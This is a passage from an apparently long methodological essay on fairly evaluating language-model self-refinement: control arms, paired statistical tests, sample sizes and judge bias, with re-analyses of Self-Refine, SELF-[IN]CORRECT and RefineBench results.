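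| the best of n drafts | the same compute would have helped as much if spent on fresh drafts |

The refined, plain and swapped-feedback versions all start from the same draft, so a lucky first attempt can't favour one of them. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how models revise text, similarly holds the draft and feedback fixed to isolate the effect of the earlier conversation.

Parts of this design appear in earlier work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared refinements written with a critique, refinements written without one, and the best of eight new answers. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for scientific reasoning, plans an experiment in which both arms get one revision but only one arm gets feedback. Both arms have the same limits on calls and output, but the plan also includes reporting the tokens actually used, because equal limits don't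 guarantee equal computation. Token use should be reported for the emails too, because refinement makes two feedback calls that the plain rewrite doesn't. If refinement is only slightly better, the developers could use the difference in tokens for extra rounds of plain rewriting and compare again.

The instruction for the plain rewrite must not reveal that anything is wrong. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested a minimal retry in which the model was told its previous answer was incorrect. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some came just from being able to rule out one option. For the emails, a neutral instruction would be to improve the draft against the criteria or return it unchanged.

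Swapped feedback is a kind of placebo because it looks like real feedback and concerns the right topic but describes another email. Some evidence suggests that such feedback could help. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 successful and 35 unsuccessful refinements of code and mathematics, and in 33% of the successes the feedback was partly wrong. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of small code-writing models, compared real criticism with placebos that had its form but not its content. When the researchers built the criticism into a reusable prompt or into added model weights, they couldn't distinguish its effects from the placebo's. Fresh feedback on a particular draft may do better than criticism stored this way.

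The swapped-feedback arm is a strict control because two drafts by the same model often share faults. If both emails omit the deadline for a complaint, feedback that points this out in one will also improve the other. When swapped feedback does as well as real feedback, the developers should check how many of its points happened to apply to the draft that received it.

The rewriting instructions also need the same scope in every arm. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) varied both the feedback and how much of an AI agent a model could edit. When a Qwen model received feedback on an unrelated category of failure, its edits repaired 65% of one group of test items if it could change only a single module, but only 8% if it rewrote everything. The researchers had used knowledge of the fault to choose the module, so the limit itself showed the model where to look. A refinement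 prompt that said to change only the second paragraph would reveal the same kind of information.

### How much the feedback adds

As described earlier, Madaan and colleagues compared rewrites with and without feedback. Their results show why the plain rewrite matters. The code figures are the percentage of programs that ChatGPT made faster, and the acronym figures are the share of preferences that went to GPT-3.5's output.

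| Version | Code optimisation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 23.9 | 41.6 |
| Rewrite without feedback | 24.8 | 48.0 |
| Rewrite with generic feedback | 26.0 | 54.0 |
| Rewrite with specific feedback | 27.5 | 56.4 |

With only the first and last rows, a reader would credit feedback with all 3.6 points of the gain on code. The middle rows divide it:

3.6 = 0.9 (rewriting) + 1.2 (generic feedback) + 1.5 (specific feedback)

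A quarter of the gain came from rewriting alone, though this estimate is rough because the margins of error are wide. Feedback mattered more in a second test of code optimisation, reported in the paper's appendix. Direct output made 9.7% of programs faster, compared with 10.4% after two rewrites without feedback and 15.6% after two rewrites with feedback. Feedback therefore accounted for 5.2 points of the 5.9-point gain over direct output.

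The same subtraction doesn't work for acronyms, because their scores are preference shares from different comparisons. First drafts won 41.6% of comparisons with fully refined acronyms, which won 56.4%, with the rest tied. The 48.0% for rewriting without feedback must come from another comparison, so subtracting 41.6 from it would wrongly credit rewriting alone with 6.4 of 14.8 points, or 43% of the gain. If that other comparison was against first drafts and had equally few ties, rewriting without feedback didn't help. To divide a gain into parts, the developers need a measure that means the same thing in every arm, such as the share of emails with correct advice.

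*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models' own feedback with unguided rewriting over ten attempts. Self-feedback changed final accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points relative to unguided rewriting, depending on the task. Feedback from the best available teacher for each model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. An optional sixth arm for the emails could therefore use feedback from a human adviser. If the rewrites still didn't improve, the weakness would probably lie in the rewriting or the judging, and better self-feedback wouldn't help much.

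### Decisions to make before the first run

The developers should write down the number of rounds, the stopping rule, the cost measure and the primary outcome before they generate any test emails.

Two rounds of refinement is a reasonable number. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, the first attempt after feedback accounted for 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five attempts together accounted for 70.8% to 86.8%. Two rounds may miss some of the benefit, so a negative result would apply only to short loops.

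Under the stopping rule, every rewriting arm runs both rounds, may return the email unchanged, and is judged on its last version. For dialogue, Madaan and colleagues instead kept the refined reply with the highest feedback score and never considered the first draft. Either rule could be reasonable, but choosing between them after seeing the results would favour refinement.

Cost is the money spent per email on input, output and any hidden reasoning, as in the earlier cost calculation. The developers estimate the average cost of refinement from a pilot run on separate requests, then set n to match it.

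The primary outcome is the refined email's win rate against the best of n drafts, because the developers want to know whether the loop is worth its cost. The other comparisons help to explain the result. Five arms make ten possible pairs, and if the ten tests were independent and no arm was really better than another, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

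*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes Holm's correction for testing many comparisons at once. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. A single primary comparison named in advance can keep the 5% threshold.

The developers also need to set an output limit that lets drafts finish, because a second call that only completed an unfinished draft would look like a correction. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave several models up to 2,048 tokens for competition mathematics problems. This limit cut off 49 of 450 responses from Qwen models before they reached a final answer, and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. A limit of 8,192 tokens cut off none of DeepSeek's. The results should include the number of unfinished drafts.

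### Judges and raters

A judge from another model family compares each pair of emails. It gets the request and both emails, with the emails in random order and no labels or feedback, and it plays no part in writing feedback or selecting drafts. People who didn't design the experiment then compare the emails for 200 of the requests under the same conditions, except that they also get notes from a housing or employment adviser, because a kind and fluent email can still contain bad legal advice.

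The developers should pick those 200 requests at random before they see the judge's verdicts. Yang and Hou report a ranking that reversed after uneven rechecking. An automatic scorer put DeepSeek's accuracy 7.9 points below Qwen's. After a panel of model judges rechecked some of the answers marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the panel had rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failed answers and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so DeepSeek had far more chances to gain.

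A report on the emails should give the average length in each arm and the raw and length-controlled win rates. It should also name the judge and publish the counts. For dialogue, Madaan and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge in their main text but GPT-3.5 in an appendix. In the same appendix, their human results for ChatGPT add up to 116%, and readers can't resolve the error without the counts.

Two simple checks can show whether the judging works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, the developers could compare two unrefined drafts written from the same prompt, with one randomly labelled "refined". The "refined" draft's win rate should be close to 50%, and a clear departure would point to a fault in the procedure. The other check is a positive control, which tests a difference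 the judge ought to detect. The developers could delete the suggested next step from some emails and see whether the judge prefers the originals.

### Testing a difference in accuracy

Suppose the adviser marks the advice in 200 emails as right or wrong, before and after refinement. Refinement corrects 20 and spoils 14, a net gain of six emails, or 3 percentage points. The other 166 have the same mark both times, so they don't help show whether refinement corrects more emails than it spoils.

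If refinement were equally likely to correct and to spoil, each of the 34 changes would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14:

p = 2 × P(at least 20 heads in 34 tosses) ≈ 0.39

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2.7 to +8.7 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. With 34 changes, the split would have to be at least 24 to 10 to be significant at the 5% level. If refinement really corrects 10% of emails and spoils 7%, the developers would need about 1,480 emails for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

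Testing both versions on the same requests takes far fewer emails than testing them on different ones. If 75% of drafts contained correct advice and the two versions answered different requests, detecting the same 3-point gain would take about 3,100 emails for each version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question and reporting the standard error of those differences as well as the two averages.

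A comparison can't reach significance when very few answers change. Yang and Hou found that raising DeepSeek's output limit fixed all five of its unfinished answers and cut off no others, but a split of five to zero still gives p = 0.0625.

Publishing the counts of corrected and spoiled emails lets readers run this test themselves, which they can't do from two accuracy figures alone. The counts also show changes that a small net difference in accuracy hides. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 1.2 points, but the model changed about a quarter of its answers.

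### Sample size for a win rate

For head-to-head comparisons, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, written as a fraction. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison when the win rate is close to 50% and there are no ties.

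| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1,225 |
| 56% | 544 |
| 60% | 196 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. To detect a win rate of 54%, the developers need about 1,200 requests, which is practical with a model judge. The 200 human comparisons can reliably detect only a preference of about 60%, so their main use is to check the judge. If the judge prefers the refined emails 58% of the time overall but people prefer them in only half of their 200 pairs, the interval around the human figure runs from 43% to 57%. This is below the judge's figure, so the developers shouldn't claim that readers prefer the refined emails.

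Many published tests are too small to reliably detect the differences they report. *evalci* cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that language test sets of the usual size lacked the power to detect many of the effects that papers had called significant.

A large p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good. To support that claim, the developers have to decide in advance which win rates are close enough to 50% for the difference to be unimportant, such as 46% to 54%. If they observe a win rate of 50.5% in 1,225 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 47.7% to 53.3%, which lies inside that range. With 200 comparisons, the interval would run from about 44% to 57%, and the result would be inconclusive because the interval extends outside the range.

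### Several ratings of the same request

The developers could get 1,200 comparisons from 300 requests by collecting four ratings of each pair, but the extra ratings would add little information about how refinement would do on other requests. If one email leaves out the deadline for a complaint, all four raters may mark it down for that reason, so the later ratings mostly confirm a fact about that one pair.

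For m ratings per request with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of comparisons is

total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 ratings give as much information as 1,200 / 2.5 = 480 independent comparisons, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 56% but not 54%. To match 1,225 independent comparisons, the developers would need about 770 requests with four ratings each, or more than 3,000 ratings. When requests are easy to find, collecting one rating on each of 1,225 requests is a much better use of raters' time.

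The same problem arises when a model writes several emails for one request, or when a test includes several paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

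A simple remedy is to resample whole requests. The program draws requests at random with replacement, keeps all the ratings for each one, and recalculates the win rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which requests were in the test. Yang and Hou used 10,000 repetitions. Raters create a similar dependence, since one who dislikes long emails will apply that preference to every pair. Spreading the work among many people helps.

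### Checklists for positive and negative claims

Kamoi and colleagues provide a checklist for researchers who claim that self-correction works. Its requirements depend on which of their three questions, set out earlier, the claim addresses.

| What the researchers should do | Unaided | With outside information | Better than other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the question and the type of system | Required | Required | Required |
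| Avoid oracle information | Required | Required | Required |
| Report the data and compute used for any fine-tuning | Required | Required | Required |
| Measure the quality of the feedback directly | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Use strong prompts for the first draft | Required | Required | – |
| Use the same model and information throughout | Required | – | – |
| Give the first draft the same tools and training where possible | – | Required | – |
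| Find the smallest training set that works, if the system needs training | – | Recommended | – |
| Test whether a trained corrector can fix a stronger model's mistakes | – | Recommended | – |
| Compare with strong alternatives at similar cost | – | – | Required |

The developers could measure the quality of the feedback on the emails by comparing it with the adviser's marks. Suppose 60 of the 200 drafts contain a factual error, and the feedback flags 15 of those along with 20 error-free drafts. The feedback has then caught 25% of the faulty drafts, and only 43% of its warnings are correct. These figures would help explain a poor result, or cast doubt on whether the feedback caused a good one.

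Researchers who claim that self-correction doesn't work have duties too. Kamoi and colleagues require them to:

- state which question the result answers and what type of system they tested;
- use strong prompts for self-correction, such as the best available methods for evaluating text without a reference answer;
- say plainly that the conditions were weak if they left out tools that would be available in real use.

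They also recommend testing with those tools. Strong correction prompts matter because a careless feedback prompt can make refinement look useless, just as a vague drafting prompt can make it look good. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend putting equal effort into both prompts, although they kept the original correction prompts in their own constrained-generation rerun.

For the emails, equal effort could mean trying ten versions of each prompt on 50 practice requests and keeping the best. A strong feedback prompt would have the model check each criterion separately, quote the sentence at fault, and say so if nothing needs changing. If the developers find a new criterion while working on the feedback prompt, such as warning people about deadlines, they have to add it to the drafting prompt as well.

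Neither checklist covers the choice of judge, the length of the texts or the sample size. A study could meet every requirement and still report a preference for longer emails, or a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### Reading a published claim

Few published experiments will include all of these controls. A reader can still work out which explanations remain open by looking for the following:

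| What to look for | What its absence means |
|---|---|
| A first prompt that states every criterion | The gain may come from fuller instructions |
| A rewrite without feedback | A second attempt alone may explain the gain |
| A stopping rule that works without the correct answer | The score may leave out answers that revision would have spoiled |
| An alternative with the same total cost | Refinement may be a poor use of the compute |
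| A final judge that took no part in the loop | The gain may reflect that judge's own mistakes |
| Text lengths for each version | The judge may have preferred longer text |
| Counts of improved and spoiled items | Readers can't run a paired test or see the damage |
| The number of separate prompts, with a confidence interval | The result may be less certain than it looks |
| Rounds and a primary outcome chosen in advance | The reported result may be the best of several attempts |
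| For a negative claim, a strong feedback prompt | The failure may apply only to a poorly designed loop |

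## What remains of the stylistic gains under fair comparison

Refinement may help more with style than with mathematics. Huang and colleagues limited their negative result to reasoning and left open the possibility of gains in style and safety. A needless revision also does less damage to prose, because a reworded sentence usually stays acceptable, while changing one number can make a right answer wrong.

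However, the work cited to support this exception includes Self-Refine and Constitutional AI, which both used weaker instructions for the first draft than for the revision. The exception is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that still needs evidence from fairer comparisons.

### Human ratings in Self-Refine

In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues report human comparisons for three tasks. The rater saw the input, the task instruction and two unlabelled outputs, and chose the output that fitted the instruction better. The table below gives win rates as percentages, counting each tie as half a win. The last column gives the win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, averaged over the three models' outputs.

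| Task | Refined preferred | First draft preferred | Even | Human win rate | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 75.0 | 21.4 | 3.6 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| Acronyms | 44.6 | 12.2 | 43.2 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Dialogue | 47.6 | 19.7 | 32.8 | 64.0 | 66.0 |

People preferred the refined text on all three tasks. For sentiment reversal and acronyms, they preferred it more strongly than GPT-4 did, so a bias specific to GPT-4 is unlikely to explain those gains.

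The paper's authors did the rating themselves, though, and hiding the labels protects against only some of the bias this could cause. Someone who has written the prompts and read many outputs may recognise a refined review by its extreme wording, or a refined reply by its length. The paper describes the refined dialogue replies as "generally more elaborate" than the originals, and the raters' choices were not corrected for length.

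The number of ratings is also unclear. The paper reports 150 examples per task, but 75.00% of 150 is 112.5. The sentiment percentages fit 140 ratings, or as few as 28. Even with 28, the split would be 21 to 6, which would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.006). The preference is probably real, but its size is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies.

A second human test, on 100 conversations, reports dialogue results separately for each model. Raters preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first drafts by 54 to 16, with 30 ties (a 69% win rate). For GPT-3.5 the split was 36 to 23, with 41 ties (56.5%), a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The model judge's win rates were 74.6% for GPT-4 and 63.6% for GPT-3.5, about six and seven points higher than the human ones.

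The raters in this test had a list of the ten desired traits in front of them when they chose between replies, so their choices are a good check on whether the loop improved those traits. The starting point was still unfair, because the drafting prompt had described two of the traits as their opposites.

Madaan and colleagues also examined errors in the dialogue loop. In their sample, 25% of the feedback was incorrect and 30% was too generic to be useful. The rewrite failed to apply good feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%. People could still prefer the refined replies overall, but these errors make it harder to attribute that preference to accurate feedback.

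### What GPT-4's match with people is worth

GPT-4 agreed with human raters between 68% and 82% of the time, but these rates need a baseline. People usually preferred the refined text, so a judge that always chose it would also agree with them often.

How often depends on the treatment of ties. GPT-4's dialogue shares add up to 100% with no ties, whereas people called 32.8% of pairs even. If both sets of shares described the same pairs, the two could have agreed on at most 67.2% of them. The reported 71% match for dialogue therefore probably leaves out the pairs that people called even. On that assumption, the comparison is:

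| Task | GPT-4's match with people (%) | Match from always choosing the refined text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 82 | 77.8 |
| Dialogue | 71 | 70.8 |
| Acronyms | 68 | 78.6 |

GPT-4 does slightly better than always making the same choice on one task, equally well on another and worse on the third. The samples may differ, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the match rates are poor evidence that GPT-4 could tell which revisions had worked. They don't undermine the human ratings, which are better evidence that readers liked the refined text.

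### A replication with the refining model as judge

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reran the loop on five of the seven tasks. They left out mathematics, which had barely improved in the original study, and code optimisation, which was complicated to run. The refining model then chose between each new version and the previous one.

| Task | Later version preferred (%) | What the researchers observed |
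|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 58.7 | Rewrites made the sentiment more and more positive |
| Constrained generation | 54.7 | Rewrites extended the previous sentence |
| Code readability | 53.3 | Rewrites made variable names longer and more descriptive |
| Dialogue | 52.4 | The model's own scores did not rise steadily |
| Acronyms | 46.5 | The model's own scores did not rise steadily |

The average is 53.1%. Jiang and colleagues call the preference for refined text marginal and argue that on some tasks the refinement loop can raise a score without using the feedback.

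That argument is convincing for sentiment, because a model can push a review further in one direction without understanding what was wrong with it. It is less convincing for variable names, since a descriptive name is often what a reader of the code wants. For constrained generation, they report that performance kept rising even when longer sentences added no new required words. If performance there means coverage, this can't be right, because coverage only rises when another required word appears. Their observation would fit a judge that favoured longer sentences.

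Most of the five preferences are also close to 50%. The original datasets had 372 conversations, 250 acronyms, 300 programs and 200 word lists. If each item were compared once, the margins of error would be between five and seven points, so none of those four results would clearly differ from an even split. The sentiment dataset had 1,000 reviews, which would give a margin of about three points, so its 58.7% preference would be well above an even split.

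### Why the two sets of figures can't be subtracted

For dialogue, Self-Refine reports a win rate of 74.6% with GPT-4, and the replication reports 52.4%. The two experiments compared different texts and used different judges, so the 22.2-point difference does not measure how much of the original result was an artefact.

Self-Refine compared the first draft with the loop's final output, whereas the replication compared each version with the one before. Several small steps can add up to a large difference. Suppose every rewrite improves on the last by the same amount, and the judge prefers the later of two neighbouring versions 58.7% of the time, as for sentiment. If the log-odds add up over four rewrites, the last version should beat the first draft with log-odds of

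4 × ln(0.587 / 0.413) = 1.41

which corresponds to a win rate of about 80%. That is close to the 76.8% from human raters. For dialogue, three steps at 52.4% would give about 57%, which is still below the human result. Real gains tend to come early, so the steps are unlikely to be equal, but the calculation shows that a marginal preference at each step can be compatible with a clear preference overall.

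For acronyms, Self-Refine returned the version with the highest feedback score, which was not necessarily the last. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, four successive acronyms were USTACCSF, TACC-SIM, TACCSF and TACC-SIMF, with scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The third scored much lower than the second, so that step would count against refinement in a comparison of consecutive versions, but Self-Refine would still return one of the two that scored 17. A 46.5% preference for later versions therefore doesn't imply that the chosen acronym was worse than the first.

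The judge may also be too unreliable to detect real improvements. Let w be the share of rewrites that are truly better and a the probability that the judge picks the better text. If neither depends on the other, the judge will prefer the rewrite in this share of comparisons:

w·a + (1 − w)(1 − a)

If 75% of rewrites are better and the judge is right 60% of the time, it will prefer the rewrite in 55% of comparisons. A result near 50% can mean that the rewrites are no better, that the judge can't tell the difference, or some of both. If the rewrites are longer, a bias towards longer text would raise the rate at which the judge prefers them.

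Jiang and colleagues' main experiment gives some reason to suspect the judge. Each model wrote several answers to a question and chose one as the best, and the researchers compared that choice with an answer picked at random. One of the four benchmarks was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended requests out of ten. Across 13 models, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.06 points lower than the random ones. The largest gain was 0.19, for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and the largest loss was 0.51, for an older Llama 2 model with 13 billion.

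So these models were no better at picking their own best open-ended answer than at picking their best solution to a mathematics problem, where the average change was also slightly negative. This weakens the case that models are especially good at judging style, though MT-Bench scores cover much more than style. The candidate answers may also have been too alike for the choice to matter, because each model produced them at a fairly low temperature. The strongest models mostly had small gains, so later models may be better judges of their own writing.

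### RefineBench and requirements the model has to find

*RefineBench*, released in November 2025, tests 34 newer models using checklists instead of preference judgements. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 marks every answer against it. A model can revise its answer until the fifth turn or stop earlier.

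As described earlier, unaided revision barely changed the share of problems models solved, but feedback on the checklist items they had missed raised it sharply.

The flat unaided results are weaker evidence about style than they might seem. Mathematics and statistics make up 484 of the 1,000 problems, and even the essay items mostly concern content. A smoother or livelier essay scores no higher. A problem also counts as solved only if the answer meets every item, so an answer that improves from meeting four of ten items to meeting nine still counts as a failure.

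The average share of items met gives a more varied picture:

| Model | Problems solved, first to fifth turn (%) | Checklist items met, first to fifth turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 → 31.3 | 72.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 → 29.1 | 53.4 → 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 → 20.8 | 64.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.0 → 12.5 | 43.3 → 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 44.8 → 34.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved more problems while meeting slightly fewer items. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the reverse. The number of problems DeepSeek-R1 solved hardly changed, but the model lost more than ten points on individual items. Most of that loss came between the second and third turns, when 19.1% of all items went from met to unmet and only 8.1% went the other way.

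GPT-5's gain of 5.2 points on individual items may come partly from finishing answers that were empty or cut off at the first turn. On that turn, it fully solved more problems than GPT-4.1 (27.5% against 23.4%) but met far fewer items overall (53.4% against 67.9%). Unfinished answers could explain this pattern, since reasoning models had a limit of 10,000 tokens. This is a guess, because there are no counts of unfinished answers to check it against.

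Performance also varied by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while gains in science and mathematics were small. The law set has 142 problems, so these are net gains of about eleven and seven problems. They are the most promising unaided results in the benchmark, because a legal essay has to cover many issues and a second reading can reveal a missing one. But GPT-5 did poorly in law, and picking the best subject after testing many models and subjects makes a lucky result more likely.

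The experiment that best explains the stylistic gains gave the models the full checklist when they revised. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. It had already reached 70.7% by the second turn, so most of the improvement came in the first rewrite after it saw the criteria. Llama-3.1-70B also improved mostly in the first rewrite, from 4.7% to 45.0%, and ended at 48.2%.

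This is a much larger version of the effect that Huang and colleagues found with required words. The models could meet many of the criteria once they were stated, but the first prompt had not stated them. A fair test of revision would put the checklist in the first prompt as well. *RefineBench* added the checklist later to find out why models fail, and it served that purpose well. When given only half of the missed items, models fixed those and still struggled with the rest.

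The marking seems good enough for these broad conclusions. Experts approved 96.1% of 854 sampled checklist items, and GPT-4.1 agreed with human judgements on 90% of 100 sampled answers, each marked on one item. An error rate of 10% per item could still distort a score that requires ten correct marks in a row, so changes of one or two points deserve little weight. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Those released in 2026 are considerably stronger, and we can't tell from these results whether they are better at finding what an answer lacks.

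### Requirements that can be stated in advance

Whether a gain survives a fair comparison depends heavily on whether someone can state the requirement before the model writes. If they can, the best alternative to refinement is usually a better first prompt, and a program can often check the result.

The clearest example of a gain that does not survive a fair comparison comes from writing with required words. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with a first prompt that asked for every word, the gain disappeared.

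More of the gain in code optimisation may remain under a fair comparison, because the first prompt was clear and specific feedback still did better than plain rewriting. But a comparison at equal compute could eliminate the gain. Madaan and colleagues list an earlier few-shot method that made 35.2% of programs faster by keeping the best of 16 samples, and 38.3% with 32. GPT-4 with refinement reached 36.0% using at most four samples, but refinement also required feedback calls and longer inputs, and the two methods may have used different underlying models.

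For code readability, the paper compares refined code with human rewrites of 60 of the same programs. In the more random of two settings, 70.0% of variables in GPT-3.5's refined code had suitable names, compared with 65.3% in the human rewrites. The two had almost the same number of comments per line. Refined code therefore did well on these measures, but code produced by one plain request to tidy the program might also do well. Longer names can also raise the naming score without making the code easier to follow, and the human preference results don't include this task.

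In the tables below, "what remains" means the part of the gain left after the listed controls. Gains are in percentage points unless the table gives a win rate.

| Requirement | Reported gain | Controls applied | What remains | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include required words | 23.0 with ChatGPT | First prompt states the requirement | No measurable gain | Fairly sure for that model and loop |
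| Make programs faster | 3.6 with ChatGPT; 5.9 in a second test | Clear first prompt; rewriting without feedback | 2.7 and 5.2 | Unsure, as equal-cost sampling might do as well |
| Give variables suitable names | 28.8 with GPT-4 | None that isolates revision | Better names than the original code, but perhaps no advantage over one plain request | Unsure |
| Meet a checklist the model can't see | −2.5 to +2.6 across models | No added information; an itemised score instead of a preference | About zero overall, with possible gains in law | Fairly sure for models up to 2025 |

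### General quality

Liveliness, warmth and rhythm are harder to specify in a prompt, so a better first prompt can't replace revision as easily. The human ratings are the best evidence that some of the gain from revision remains under a fair comparison. Their margins of 14 to 27 points above an even split are probably upper limits for the loops tested, since better drafting prompts should have produced first drafts that were harder to beat.

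For sentiment reversal, a first prompt that asked for extreme language would probably recover much of the gain in vividness. For dialogue, the experiment would have to be repeated to find out how much the faulty drafting prompt contributed. The loop also returned the highest-scoring refined reply, so some of the benefit may have come from choosing among several attempts.

Selection may also have contributed to the gain on acronyms. By the paper's confidence intervals, that gain was statistically significant only for GPT-4. Most of the gain also appeared when the feedback was generic and did not diagnose the first attempt.

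Other human ratings add only a little evidence. The essay experiment had the fairest set-up, with one rubric throughout and outside raters, but it was small. Constitutional AI's raters never compared a revised answer with a well-prompted first answer. All these ratings cover models from 2023 or earlier. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested newer models on general instructions and corrected for length, but they used a model as the judge.

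| Kind of writing | Reported gain | Controls applied | What remains | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | Human win rate of 76.8% | Hidden labels | More vivid reviews, but little improvement in reversing the sentiment | Fairly sure that readers noticed a difference; unsure that it needed revision |
| Dialogue | Human win rates of 64.0% overall and 69.0% for GPT-4 | Hidden labels in the first test | Anything from nothing to most of the gain | Very unsure, because of the drafting prompt |
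| Acronyms | Human win rate of 66.2% | Hidden labels; generic feedback in a separate test | Possibly a small gain, much of it from further attempts | Unsure |
| Personal essays | Rising scores from the guiding judge | Outside human raters; shared rubric | Better grammar with GPT-3.5; some overall improvement with GPT-4 | Moderately sure, with only 23 essays |
| General instructions | 13.8 over two rounds, for a model trained to revise | Length control | 2.9 after one round and −0.7 after two | Moderately sure about length; no human ratings |
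| Less harmful answers | Lower harm scores after revision | None for the missing first instruction | A useful way to make training data, with an unknown advantage over a clear first prompt | Unsure |
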